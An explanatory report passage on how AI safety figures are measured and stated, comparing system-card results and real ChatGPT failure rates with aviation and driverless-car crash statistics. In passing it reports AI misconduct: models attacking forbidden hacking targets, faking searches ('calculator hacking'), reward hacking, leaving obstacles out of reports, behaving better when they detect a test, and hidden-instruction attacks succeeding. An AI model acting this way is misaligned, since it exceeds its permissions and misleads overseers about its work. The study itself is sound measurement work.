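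A model that refused every request would score 100 percent, so readers also need to know how often a model refuses harmless requests. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of them, up from 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) leads with a comparison in which the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure comes from a simulation of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers took 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another model imitated the files and services involved. An automated monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

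OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for Astra (0.063 percent of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135 percent). Allowing for chance, Astra's true rate could be about 30 to 70 percent lower than Sol's. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because customers' tasks differ from its engineers' tasks.

The table compares these figures with several others.

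| Figure | Events counted | Prompts or tasks | Safeguards | Real traffic or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5, harmless response rate | Harmless replies to single requests | Requests that break the usage policy | Not specified in the card's summary | Test set |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5, agent tests | Malicious requests refused; benign and dual-use security tasks assisted | Coding and computer-use tasks | Extra production safeguards off | Test set |
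| OpenAI, Astra, challenging prompts | Replies that comply with safety policy | Conversations built around cases that earlier models handled badly | Safeguards outside the model off | Hard test |
| OpenAI, Astra, workplace tasks | Unintended results, such as an unauthorized purchase | Deliberately ambiguous tasks in simulated office software | Reported with and without a policy on asking the user first | Hard test |
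| OpenAI, Astra, hidden instructions | Scenarios in which at least one of 15 attacks works | 1,810 attacks selected by the testing company Gray Swan | On | Hard test |
| OpenAI, Astra, Codex simulation | Tasks flagged for serious misbehavior | Past tasks from OpenAI staff | Codex's normal software and instructions | Close to real traffic inside OpenAI |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Replies with a given kind of failure | Sampled ChatGPT conversations | As in the live product | Real traffic, with exclusions |

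### An average over real traffic

Total harm depends on how often each kind of request occurs, which an average over real traffic reflects and a hard test leaves out. The average can also show whether a new version does better than the last one across everything people use it for. IATA's worldwide rate serves the same purpose for airlines.

Williams and colleagues had an AI grader check about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks in March 2026, and smaller samples for three earlier models, for 20 kinds of failure. The table lists some of their rates alongside the results of OpenAI's hard tests for two successive models.

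| Kind of failure | Hard test, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT, failures per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% to 6.7% | 88.7 to 110.2 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 9.1% to 16.9% | 11.4 to 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime) | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

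Help with violent crime became more common in the test and less common in real use. Extremist content never appeared in the test results but became more than five times as frequent in ChatGPT. Across three releases, the direction of change in the hard tests matched real use in 16 of 27 cases, compared with about 13 or 14 expected from guessing. This is good evidence that hard tests are a poor guide to trends in everyday use, at least for OpenAI's models.

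Across the nine kinds of harmful content in the hard tests, failures add up to 225 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 274 for GPT-5.4, a rise of 22 percent. These sums slightly overstate the share of bad replies because one reply can fall into two categories. OpenAI can use the total to judge whether its product is causing more harm overall, and a regulator could too if OpenAI published it regularly and kept the categories and the grader the same.

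The total counts all unsafe replies equally, regardless of severity. Sexual content makes up 40 percent of it, and unsafe replies about self-harm make up roughly 1 percent. If self-harm failures tripled, from 3.7 to 11.1 per 100,000, the total would still fall if sexual content fell by 10 percent. Accident rates have the same weakness, since a broken ankle and a crash can each count as one accident, but aviation also publishes fatal accident rates. A parent worried about a depressed teenager needs the self-harm rate, preferably for teenagers.

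The average also excludes business accounts, software that calls the models directly, Codex, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Coding agents such as Codex can delete files or leak passwords, so these exclusions remove some of the uses where a failure could do the most harm. Worldwide airline accident rates similarly exclude business jets.

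A sample can easily miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 700,000 would miss it 93 percent of the time. By the same rule of thumb that applied to commuter airlines with no fatal accidents, finding no failures in 700,000 conversations shows only that the rate is probably below one in 233,000. In a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, a one-in-10-million failure would happen ten times a day on average.

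### When the mix is stable enough

If airlines flew half as much, the pooled US accident rate would rise by a quarter, even though no flight became more dangerous. Chat traffic can shift much faster than air traffic, because a new feature, a news event or the start of the school year changes what people ask for.

Williams and colleagues measured part of this effect by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release period and from GPT-5.2's, with everything else the same. Changing the conversations altered the failure rate by a factor of up to about 2.5, depending on the kind of failure. So when a single category changes by less than that between versions, the users may have changed instead of the model. In the typical category, rates also varied more within one model's release than from one model to the next. Users don't account for all of that variation, because OpenAI was adjusting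 its instructions to the models during those periods.

The best answer to this problem is to give both models the same mix of requests. A method called deployment simulation does this by taking real conversations with the old model, deleting its last reply and having the new model write that reply instead. It got the direction of change right in 20 of the 27 cases, including 12 of the 13 where the real rate changed by at least half.

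It was less good at predicting how often each failure would occur. For GPT-5.4 it did no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. One failure was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The nine harmful-content forecasts together predicted a 6 percent fall, but the total rose 22 percent. New kinds of requests could explain some of that gap, but the researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the live product.

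A comparison that holds the mix of uses fixed is therefore the better guide to whether the model improved, while the rate in actual traffic is the better guide to total harm. Reporting only one of them can mislead readers in the same way as a pooled accident rate. An average over real traffic is most reliable when a mature product has a steady set of uses and nobody is adding tools to it, and such periods may be short.

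### Safety as a property of the use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write a newsletter about the limits of AI, reject the idea of a safety figure for a model on its own. In their example, someone asks a model to write an email that tells a colleague about an urgent deadline and asks them to open a link. The email could be ordinary office work or phishing, depending on whether the page behind the link is harmful, and the model has no access to that page. To ensure that the model never wrote phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

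Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that one cannot properly ask whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and for what. They want most defenses against misuse placed where the harm would happen, such as in email scanners that block malicious links. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They apply the argument mainly to misuse and consider it weaker for accidents and bias.

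According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineers already work this way. They assess a self-driving car for an operating envelope of particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of the most capable AI models mostly concerns hazards not tied to a particular application, such as instructions for making bombs or a model's ability to evade human control. A chat assistant that takes any question has no equivalent of the document that lists an airline's approved airports and routes.

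OpenAI's workplace tests show how much the setting can matter. Testers gave the models tasks in simulated email, sales and project software, both with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default.

| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
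|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Sending out private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sol, made unauthorized transactions about five times as often without the policy, so a company that builds its own product on Sol without the policy can't rely on the 7.4 percent figure. Similarly, the buyer of a used airliner can't rely on the previous operator's accident rate.

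The same table supports the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Astra did better than Sol in every row, with and without the policy, so some of its advantage probably carries over to other settings. The size of the advantage carries over less well, since Astra's overall rate was about 5.5 times lower than Sol's without the policy and 2.7 times lower with it.

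Cullen mostly writes about where to put protections, while the argument about context also concerns what a safety figure can mean, so both can be right. Aviation gives some support to each. An engine's reliability partly carries over when an airplane is sold, but personal flying under Part 91 had roughly 27 times the fatal accident rate of corporate flying under the same Part.

Separate figures for each use would help people who choose or build a particular product, but the data quickly become sparse. The rates Williams and colleagues found imply that their samples contained about 10 unsafe replies on self-harm for GPT-5.2 and about 26 for GPT-5.4. The rate fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that size. Splitting those replies by age group or country would produce rates based on very few events, like the accident rate for a handful of commuter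 carriers.

Developers may also not know which use a conversation belongs to. The NTSB can look up whether a flight operated under Part 121 or Part 135, but a request to explain how a lock works could come from a locksmith, a novelist or a burglar.

### The most dangerous configuration

An attacker who wants help breaking into a hospital's network will look for the version of a model with the weakest protections and keep trying until something works. One view is that a safety figure should therefore measure how the system behaves at its worst, not on average over millions of harmless conversations. Some aviation operators similarly sought lighter rules by selling sightseeing flights as flight instruction.

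One model can have several configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 1 September release describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A misuse rate for Fable would be a poor guide to what someone with access to Mythos could do. Anthropic's November pair follows the same pattern, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

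Tests without safeguards can also reveal behavior that would rarely appear in ordinary traffic. Without the extra production safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, and it was also the most willing to help with benign security work. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in a system that was off limits. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release and found that it sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises.

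Worst-case figures help people design safeguards and decide who gets access. They don't measure total harm, which also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises. As with accidents, the overall failure rate is that frequency multiplied by the chance of failure each time.

GPT-5.4 failed 16.9 percent of the hard test on violence and 0.0137 percent of real replies. If only requests as hard as those in the test caused failures, about one real request in 1,230 would be that hard. The true share could be quite different, because milder requests also cause some failures and the live product has safeguards that the test lacked. Similarly, the accident rate for jets in Western and Central Africa is a useful warning to passengers there, but it is little help in estimating how many people die in jet crashes worldwide.

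The choice of unit matters as much for AI safety figures as it does for accident rates on short and long flights. Gray Swan tried to hijack Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads as it works. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.6 percent per attempt for Astra and 2.1 percent for Sol. A company could accurately quote either the per-attempt figure or the 15-attempt figure. The 15-attempt figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, though such an attacker could make more than 15 attempts.

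A worst-case figure may also be too low, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it, much as a pilot flies more carefully beside an examiner. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of each kind of conventional test as a test, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples at one high setting and 51 percent at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

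The best reply to the worst-case view is that nobody can be sure they have found the worst case. Testers only report the most dangerous configuration they tried, so the rate they publish is a lower limit on what a skilled attacker could achieve. A result of zero, as in Astra's hacking exercise, doesn't rule out failures on other tasks, a point OpenAI makes about its own result of zero.

### Choosing which figures to publish

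Separate figures are harder to misread than an average, but a company can choose which ones to publicize. GPT-5.4's failures on violent wrongdoing fell by 36 percent compared with GPT-5.2, while its failures across all nine categories together rose by 22 percent. A press release could have accurately reported only the fall. A single public target, like the one for ICAO's European states, removes that choice.

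OpenAI's short overview of Astra reports that serious flags halved. The full card also reports that flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. The overview does disclose that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

OpenAI's next release was also hard to reduce to one verdict. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. They were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In response, OpenAI adjusted the models' limits on high-risk requests. The weaker resistance to jailbreaks would matter most to someone choosing a chatbot for strangers to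 use, and the omissions would matter more to an office using it for reports.

Independent testers can choose which figures to publish instead of leaving that choice to the developer. Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 indicators, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, or cheating a test's scoring without doing the task, at 0.8 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result on attacks through hidden instructions, at 2.3 percent. Ranking whole companies by any single indicator would therefore be misleading. An outside tester can also pick indicators badly, but has less reason to pick ones that flatter the developer.

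Outsiders can also estimate everyday failure rates, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, through OpenAI's newer models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. About 64 percent of the time, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better. They can serve as a rough check on a developer's claims but are too crude to confirm a small improvement.

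Another remedy is to fix the list of figures before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues registered their 20 categories and scoring rules in advance. They later found that they had typed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The mistake had made their method look better, and because the comparison was public, they had to report that the corrected comparison no longer favored it.

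## What could serve as types of operation and phases for general-purpose AI

Publishing separate safety figures for an AI system requires an agreed way to classify its uses, and nobody has one yet. Aviation's categories work because the operator knows before departure which rules govern the flight, a certificate holder or pilot is responsible for it, someone counts or at least estimates the amount of flying, and the FAA can act against operators who break the limits. Each of these conditions fails at times (Bering Air flight 445 took off overweight, and the survey of charter hours may be far off), but together they usually let the NTSB assign an accident to a category and calculate a rate.

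| Feature | Scheduled airline | Driverless taxi service | General-purpose AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type known in advance | Yes, from the aircraft, schedule and certificate | Yes, from the city and the type of road | Partly: the developer knows the account and the tools, but not the purpose |
| Responsible operator | The airline | The company running the cars | Partly: the developer, any company building on the model and the user share the role |
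| Counted exposure | Hours and departures, reported to the government | Miles, counted by the company | Only inside each company, which rarely publishes totals |
| Enforced limits | Operations specifications, with FAA oversight | The service area, which the software enforces | Partly: usage policies, access tiers and tool permissions |

The three kinds of limit on AI use differ in strength. Users agree to a usage policy, but someone who lies about their purpose may get around it. An access tier restricts who can use a version of the model, as when Anthropic releases one model as both Fable and Mythos with different safeguards. Tool permissions are most like an airline's list of approved airports, because software enforces them. An agent without a web browser or payment tool can't buy anything, whatever a user or attacker writes.

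Some limits exist in only one product. OpenAI's policy on when to ask for confirmation applies by default to its own users, but a company that builds software on the same model can leave it out. If a clinic's booking assistant runs on a developer's model inside another company's software, three organizations share the responsibility that an airline holds alone.

### Operational design domain

Automated driving falls between aviation and general-purpose AI. A self-driving car uses machine learning and meets unpredictable surroundings, but it does only one job. Its developers define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the system to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)*, a glossary entry from the software company Voxel51, traces the term to SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation, and lists road types, geographic areas, speeds, weather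 and time of day as typical conditions.

An operational design domain (ODD) is narrower than an airline's operating envelope, which also covers crew rest, maintenance and dispatch, but it limits safety records in the same way. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says the cities where it operates get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rates nor the human rates it uses for comparison include driving in snow. More miles in those cities wouldn't show how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

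### How Waymo states its crash rates

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crash rate with a human benchmark, the rate at which people crash passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. The table shows crashes in which anyone was reported injured.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
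|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rate varies far more between cities than Waymo's does, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on where the company operates. Excluding San Francisco lowers the reduction from 82 percent to 73. The reduction is large in every city, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same kinds of streets.

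The exact percentage also depends on a correction for unreported crashes. According to a government estimate, drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo adds that underreporting may vary by place, which a national estimate can't reflect.

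Waymo separates its results by type of crash as well as by city. At human rates, its cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 169 rear-end injury crashes. They were in 15 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all the injury crashes Waymo's cars were in, which the overall reduction of 82 percent doesn't show.

The company leaves freeways out because it has driven too few miles on them, and for the same reason it gives no separate rate for fatal crashes. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than would be expected at human rates, or three crashes instead of 58.

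Waymo also advises against comparing its cars with a national average. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, its researchers compared the 50 most populous US urban areas and found that the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 8.4 times as high for drivers in Memphis as for drivers in Boston. A mediocre driver in Boston could therefore look excellent compared with the national average. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) notes that the comparison leaves out vehicle age and driver-assistance features.

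A pooled result can conceal an exception. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own table shows 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results could be right because they cover different years and count different events. Austin probably supplied few of the institute's miles.

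### How Tesla states its crash rates

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash rate therefore measures the car and driver together, just as a coding agent's failure rate measures the agent and user together when the user approves each step.

Tesla's older figures compared different mixes of roads. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) gives 0.18 accidents per million miles for Tesla's simpler Autopilot system and 1.53 for the average US vehicle. The US average covered every road, while Autopilot's miles were mostly on highways, which have few intersections and no pedestrians crossing. Part of the eightfold gap therefore came from where people used the system. An airline would gain a similar advantage by comparing its accident rate during cruise with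 another airline's rate during landing.

Tesla now separates highways from other roads, but the US average for each is an estimate. Tesla explains that the government's databases don't have a comparable split, so it borrows one from its own manually driven cars:

US highway rate = overall US rate × (manual Tesla highway rate / overall manual Tesla rate)

Dividing FSD's highway rate by this estimate gives:

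(FSD highway rate / manual Tesla highway rate) × (overall manual Tesla rate / overall US rate)

The comparison with the average US car therefore equals the comparison with manually driven Teslas multiplied by a constant that is the same on every type of road. The constant reflects every difference between Teslas and other cars, including age. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old. He examined Tesla's claims of November 2025, including seven times fewer major collisions and five times fewer collisions off the highway. He concluded that none of them "stand up to scrutiny" and called Tesla's document marketing.

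The comparison within Tesla's own fleet is better evidence, and it gives smaller gains. EVwire lists Tesla's claimed reductions in major collisions in North America in 2025: 44.7 percent on highways, 68.8 percent on arterial roads, 49.6 percent on urban roads and 40.3 percent on local streets. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard gives the same range, 40 to 69 percent, against manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. A sevenfold reduction would be 86 percent. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and if they take over in difficult conditions, the manually driven miles will be harder.

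Different road types also produce different published collision rates for the same system. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles, based on 830 collisions. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives one per 2.9 million miles, compared with one per 505,000 for the average driver. That ratio of 5.7 is closer to Tesla's off-highway claim than to its sevenfold claim, so the 2.9 million figure probably excludes highways.

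Tesla's European test fleet drove 793,000 miles on FSD without a collision that the company attributes to the system. An average US driver has one major collision per 505,000 miles, and at that rate would have about a one-in-five chance of driving 793,000 miles without one. The fleet's record is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### How Europe's aviation regulator uses the same idea

EASA adopted the ODD for machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, which describes the conditions in which the whole system should work. The ODD covers only the machine-learning component and describes the same conditions in the detail that engineers need to choose training data.

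A hypothetical camera system that finds the runway for a pilot might have an operational domain of daytime approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometers of visibility. Its operational design domain (ODD) would add ranges for sun angle, image brightness and the size of the runway in the picture. Engineers would collect training images across all those ranges, and in service the system would check whether its camera input was still within them.

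Writing down those ranges is hard even for one component. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center say in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and they propose a standard table format. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), by Emmanuelle Escorihuela of Airbus and her coauthors, presents a method that starts from the parameters of the data, whereas the method for road vehicles starts from driving scenarios.

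For general-purpose AI, a domain of permitted actions is more practical than a domain of permitted inputs, because nobody can list the parameters of everything people might type into a chat assistant. Developers can, however, list which files a system may open, which accounts it may use and how much it may spend.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. In June 2026, a proposed third issue of its concept paper added systems that work with a person present only remotely, or with nobody present (EASA (2026)). In September, EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that evidence should show a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It suggested that they ask applicants "What should the system not be used for?", a question few developers of general-purpose AI could answer briefly.

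### Candidate types of use

A useful division would group uses with similar failure rates, and the developer would know which group a use belongs to before the work starts. Each group would also contain enough failures to calculate a rate.

**Subject of use.** Sorting conversations by subject, such as medicine, law or schoolwork, is the most natural division for a reader. A developer can have an AI grader label a sample of past conversations by subject, much as Williams and colleagues did for failures. But the labels come after the conversation, and the subject can change partway through, for example from a recipe to a question about mixing medicines. Subject is therefore more useful for reporting rates than for setting limits in advance.

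AI use could be divided by kind of user. Developers know whether an account belongs to a consumer, a business or a programmer calling the model directly, but they know a user's age less reliably. The weakness of this division is that one person uses the same account for many things. Part 91 has a similar weakness, since it covers both corporate and personal flying.

**Degree of autonomy and access.** EASA already sorts AI by how much it does without a person. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while the person keeps full oversight and can override it. At Level 3, it has authority to act, with remote monitoring or none. A chat assistant that drafts a letter would be at Level 1, a coding agent working under the user's eye at Level 2, and a coding agent left to run overnight at Level 3.

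The software can usually identify the level and the tools before a task begins, and the failure rate appears to depend on them. In OpenAI's office tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions about five times as often without the confirmation policy, though the gap could differ in everyday use. A user can change the level partway through a task by telling an agent to stop asking for approval.

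The EU AI Act names areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. This classification is the closest thing AI has to aviation's legal types, because it carries legal duties. But it depends on a system's intended purpose, and a general assistant has no single purpose. A company that adapts one to rank job applicants takes on duties that the assistant's developer may not have had. The Act's serious-incident provisions would also supply only the numerator of a rate, because they don't require companies to publish how much people use each system.

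Autonomy and access look like the best main division, because the developer can observe and enforce them. Within each level, a developer could also separate out the subjects where a failure does the most harm, such as self-harm or medical advice. More divisions would soon leave too few failures in each category to give a reliable rate, as happened with commuter carriers.

### Units of exposure

The choice between counting failures per message, conversation, user or task matters in the same way as the choice between flight hours and departures. Messages are the easiest unit to count, and OpenAI's published rates for ChatGPT use replies. GPT-5.4 wrongly produced graphic violence in about one reply in 7,300. If failures were independent and conversations averaged ten replies, that would be about one conversation in 730, and someone who got 200 replies a month would have a 2.7 percent chance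 of at least one such failure each month. Most people's risk would be far lower, because these failures are likely to cluster among users who ask for violent material.

Each unit suits a different question. A rate per user is useful to a parent or a school, but it rises when people use the product more. A rate per conversation gives a two-line exchange the same weight as a three-hour one. For agents, the task is the best unit because it is what the user asked for, although tasks range from renaming a file to building a website.

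Comparisons of AI with people can also mislead when the two rates count different things, as Waymo shows with US road data. In 2022 police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compares its own rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes makes its cars look almost twice as bad as they are. The same error is possible when ten agents work on one task, because one failure is 0.1 failures per agent but one failure per task.

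### Candidate phases

The late turns of a long conversation may be a dangerous phase. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Tests that send single requests, such as Anthropic's standard measure, can't detect this. Developers could publish failures per 100,000 replies separately for early and late turns. But people who talk for hours probably differ from those who ask one question, so a higher late rate would not prove that length caused the failures. Replaying the same request at different points in a conversation would test this better.

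For agents, the natural way to divide steps is by whether the user can undo them. Reading files and drafting text resemble cruise, where there is usually time to notice a problem and correct it. Sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting a database is more like landing. Developers can count these steps from the software's logs, so they are easier to identify than dangerous moments in a conversation.

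EASA's concept paper offers a model for limits that vary by phase. It separates all the tasks a system may ever perform from those assigned to it at a given moment. In its example, a system that controls altitude may only monitor and manage speed during cruise, but may also handle flaps, ailerons and thrust during initial climb. Similarly, an AI agent could be allowed to read anything in a folder throughout a task but need approval for each deletion.

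Current tests cover the phases unevenly. OpenAI's simulation of Codex replaced only the last step of each past task, so it could not detect new failures in the earlier steps. A full record would divide the failures in each phase by the number of steps in that phase, just as Boeing's data let readers divide the accidents in each phase of flight by the minutes spent in it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

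Suppose people use one AI model for three things, and the model and its safeguards stay the same from January to June. All the numbers here are invented.

| Use | Failures per 100,000 tasks | Messages or steps per task | Share of tasks in January | Share of tasks in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 2 | 2 | 85% | 70% |
| Health questions | 10 | 4 | 10% | 15% |
| Agent working in the user's accounts | 50 | 40 | 5% | 15% |

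The pooled rates per 100,000 tasks are:

January: 0.85 × 2 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 5.2

June: 0.70 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 50 = 10.4

The pooled rate has doubled, but someone who only edits text faces the same risk in June as in January. Weighting the June rates by January's mix gives 5.2 again, as it should, because the model hasn't changed.

The rate per message barely changed. In January, 100 tasks took 410 messages or steps on average, and in June they took 800, so the pooled rate rose only about 3 percent, from 1.27 to 1.30 failures per 100,000 messages. The company could truthfully announce that its failure rate was almost flat, while a critic could truthfully say that it had doubled per task. The agent is only slightly worse than text editing per message (1.25 against 1), although it is 25 times worse per task. Long tasks spread failures over more messages, just as long flights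 spread the risk of landing over more hours.

### What a quoted figure would have to state

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a safety figure for a general-purpose AI system:

- **The event:** what counts as a failure, how severe it has to be, and whether people or software made the judgment.
- **The counts:** the number of failures, the amount of exposure and the unit. If there were no failures, the figure should be an upper limit instead of zero.
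- **The configuration:** the model version, the product, the safeguards, the tools and how far the system could act without approval.
- **The source of the data:** real use or a test, the dates, and which accounts or features the developer left out.
- **The mix:** each main type of use, with its share of exposure in the same unit and its own rate, including any use too rare to affect the average but likely to cause serious harm.
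- **The comparison, if there is one:** the same events, unit and mix for both systems, or for the system and the people it is compared with.

An adequate statement for the agent in the example could be: "In June, agents with access to users' accounts in our consumer app, running with default safeguards, had 75 serious failures in 150,000 tasks, or 50 per 100,000. An AI grader identified the failures and staff checked them. Agents performed 15 percent of all tasks, and we excluded business accounts."
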